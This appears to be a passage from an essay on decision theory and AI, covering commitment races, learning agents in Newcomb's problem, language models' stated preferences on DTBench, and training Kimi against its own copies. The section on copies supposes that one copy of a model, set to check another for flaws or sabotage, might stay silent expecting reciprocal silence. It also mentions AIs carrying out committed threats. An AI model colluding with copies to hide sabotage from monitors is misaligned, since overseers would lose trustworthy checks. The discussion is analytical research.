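Agents that want to cooperate still have to agree on terms. Suppose two programs must divide $10 and get nothing if their demands add up to more. By Tennenholtz's theorem, every way of splitting the money is a program equilibrium. But if each designer submits a program that insists on $9 for herself and $1 for the other, the programs' texts don't match, so each program punishes the other and nobody gets anything. Barasz and colleagues acknowledge that programs like FairBot turn other games into bargaining problems but don't solve those problems. Oesterheld's distant agents face a similar difficulty, because they must all arrive at the same weights for everyone's goals without talking. He suggests weights that give everyone the same gain from the compromise.

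When terms are still open to negotiation, an agent benefits from committing to its demand first. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws her steering wheel out of the window wins, unless the other driver has just done the same. Yudkowsky used this comparison in 2009 when wondering how agents that follow his theory would negotiate, and wrote that the subject quickly leads into "very dangerous territory". A LessWrong post of August 2019 called this "the commitment races problem", the name Dai and others now use.

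When agents can predict each other, which one effectively commits first has little to do with which one acts first. In Slepnev's number game, the person who wrote 9 was in the same position as the driver with no steering wheel, because the agent could foresee the 9 and had to adapt to it. If two powerful AIs commit in this way, they could carry out threats that neither would have made after more thought.

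The forum theories make this problem harder to avoid. An agent following CDT treats the other agent's commitment as fixed and gives in to it. An agent following updateless decision theory (UDT) refuses if being known to refuse would have prevented the demand, but the other agent may have committed itself to ignoring such refusals. Predicting each other more accurately doesn't settle which agent should give way.

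### What learning programs do

The experiments began with reinforcement learning, in which a program tries different acts and repeats those that earn the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested simple learning programs on a prisoner's dilemma and on a version of Newcomb's problem in which a robot decides whether to make a repair. In both, the programs learned to choose the act with the highest expected utility, as one would expect, because they respond to average rewards without modeling what causes them.

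James Bell, Linda Linsefors, Caspar Oesterheld and Joar Skalse showed in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021) that the outcome can be quite different if the predictor knows how likely the program is to choose each act but not which one it will choose this time. Suppose a program takes one box with probability q, and the predictor fills the opaque box with the same probability. Whichever act the program happens to try, the box is full with probability q:

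- One-boxing earns q × $1,000,000 on average.
- Two-boxing earns q × $1,000,000 + $1,000 on average.

The program learns that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so it does so more often, and the box is then full less often. This continues until the program always takes both boxes and gets $1,000, when it could have had a million. Bell and colleagues proved that standard learning programs of this type can settle on a policy only if every act the policy uses is best given that the program follows that policy. In some games they never settle.

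The two results show that a learning program doesn't have a decision theory of its own in any simple sense. It learns to take one box if the prediction tracks its individual choices, and two if the prediction tracks only its general tendency.

Ideas from the forums also continue to influence the design of such programs. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) includes Newcomb's problem in a study of agents that consider a set of probability distributions and prepare for the worst one. Vanessa Kosoy and a collaborator developed this approach on an online forum for AI alignment research.

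### Asking language models

Language models can explain their choices, so researchers can ask them about decision theory directly. In December 2024 Oesterheld, Ethan Perez of Anthropic and several others released DTBench, a set of questions about Newcomblike problems. Some questions test capability by asking what EDT or CDT would recommend in a story, and others test attitudes by asking what the model itself would do. According to *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas*, the attitude section has 130 questions, and each answer counts as agreeing with EDT only, CDT only, both or neither.

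More capable models favoured one-boxing more, whether the researchers measured capability by their own questions or by general tests. In 2026 the dataset's developers found that the pattern had become very strong among Anthropic's models, with a correlation of 0.97 between scores on the capability questions and a preference for answers that conflict with CDT. The correlation was 0.55 for OpenAI's models and 0.8 for all models together. The developers also reported that Anthropic had found the same pattern in its own tests, which it published with Claude Opus 4.7 and again in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

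Nobody knows why more capable models tend to favor one-boxing. Better reasoning may lead to one-boxing, as many people on LessWrong believe. But models also learn from text on the internet, where one-boxers have written a great deal about decision theory, and more capable models may have learned more of it. Other companies may also have trained their models on the output of Anthropic's models, which could have picked up the tendency that way. The published correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

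Some LessWrong readers took Anthropic's results as a sign that its models are converging on FDT. The dataset is poorly suited to showing this, because EDT and FDT agree on nearly all of its questions. A member of the dataset team reviewed 17 questions on which Claude Opus 4.7 did not fully agree with EDT and thought that FDT gave the same answer as EDT on 13 of them, which would mean that most of these departures from EDT were also departures from FDT.

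When people ask models which theory they prefer, the forum theories do better. According to the Kimi post, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each chose FDT 100 times out of 100. But answers can depend on how the question is worded. In another test, Claude Fable took both boxes when asked in the usual way, but only one box when told to ignore what most philosophers think.

An informal test from early 2026 suggests that models may know the accepted answer better than the reason for it. *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder* reports that seven leading models, including Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, all took one box. The writer then asked whether they would change their minds if the prize in the opaque box were $1,001 instead of $1 million. Only DeepSeek and Kimi switched to two-boxing. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the averages are:

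- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,001 = $990.99
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $2,001 = $1,010.01

Two-boxing is therefore better even under EDT and FDT, unless the predictor is right more than 99.95% of the time. Grok did this calculation, got about the same figures, and still chose one box. The writer thought this showed that Grok was reasoning from principle, but no theory in this debate has a principle that would justify that choice. The writer ran only a few conversations with each model, so the test is better evidence that such mistakes happen than of how common they are.

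### When the other player really is a copy

Lewis suggested in 1979 that a pattern of bits in a computer could serve as a replica of a player in Newcomb's problem. Companies now run many copies of the same language model at once, often with nearly the same instructions. If one copy would cooperate in some situation, the others probably would too. An AI may therefore encounter in ordinary work the kind of correlation that philosophers invented twins and super-predictors to produce.

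The copies may give different answers, since language models usually pick their words partly at random, but they have the same probability of giving each answer. If a copy knew that probability exactly, it would learn nothing more about the other's choice from its own. It normally doesn't know the probability, so an evidential theorist would say that its decision to cooperate is evidence that the other will cooperate too.

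It is unclear which decision theory would make such copies safer. Some safety methods use one copy of a model to check another's work for flaws or sabotage. A copy that reasons by EDT might keep quiet about a flaw, expecting other copies to then keep quiet about its own. A copy that follows CDT has less reason to collude. But CDT could also lead copies to work against each other when their users want them to cooperate, and it leaves them open to bets that lose them money. Three of the dataset's developers have been raising funds for a project with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, partly because they fear companies will train models towards CDT without noticing.

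The Kimi experiment shows how that could happen. Researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a language model from China, on prisoner's dilemmas against its own copies. Each player got 1 point if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other lost 1. For each dilemma, the model produced 16 answers, and the researchers scored each answer by its average result against the other 15. Training then made the answers with above-average scores more likely.

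Suppose that half of the 16 answers cooperate. The scores are:

- Each cooperating answer: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) ÷ 15 = about −0.07
- Each defecting answer: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) ÷ 15 = about 1.07

The average is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely. This happens whenever some copies cooperate and others defect, for the same reason that Bell and colleagues' learning program ends up taking both boxes. Training rewards an answer for doing better than its copies, so the model moves towards a state in which every copy defects and gets 0.

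In one of the stories, two stalls at a fair can each cut their prices or keep them high. Before training, the model went through the standard argument for cutting them, then cited Hofstadter's superrationality and chose to keep them high because its copy would do the same. The researchers trained the model for 70 rounds, until its behaviour stopped changing.

The training also changed what the model said about decision theory in general. In 1,000 trials, it became 3.4 times as likely to name CDT as the correct theory. On the attitude questions in DTBench, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Before training, the model never called it irrational to cooperate with a twin in a prisoner's dilemma, and afterwards it did so 18 times out of 20. But when the researchers asked whether LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in the same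 dilemma, it answered no all 20 times, both before and after training. Apparently, mentioning LessWrong was enough to make the model return to the forum's arguments.

The researchers designed the experiment to produce this effect with few resources, and they think it very unlikely that a company would train a model directly on dilemmas that pit it against its copies. Training in which many AIs work together or compete could have a similar effect, but the pressure towards CDT might be much weaker, and companies might easily reverse it with other training. They propose that one team try to produce the effect under more realistic conditions while another tries to prevent it.
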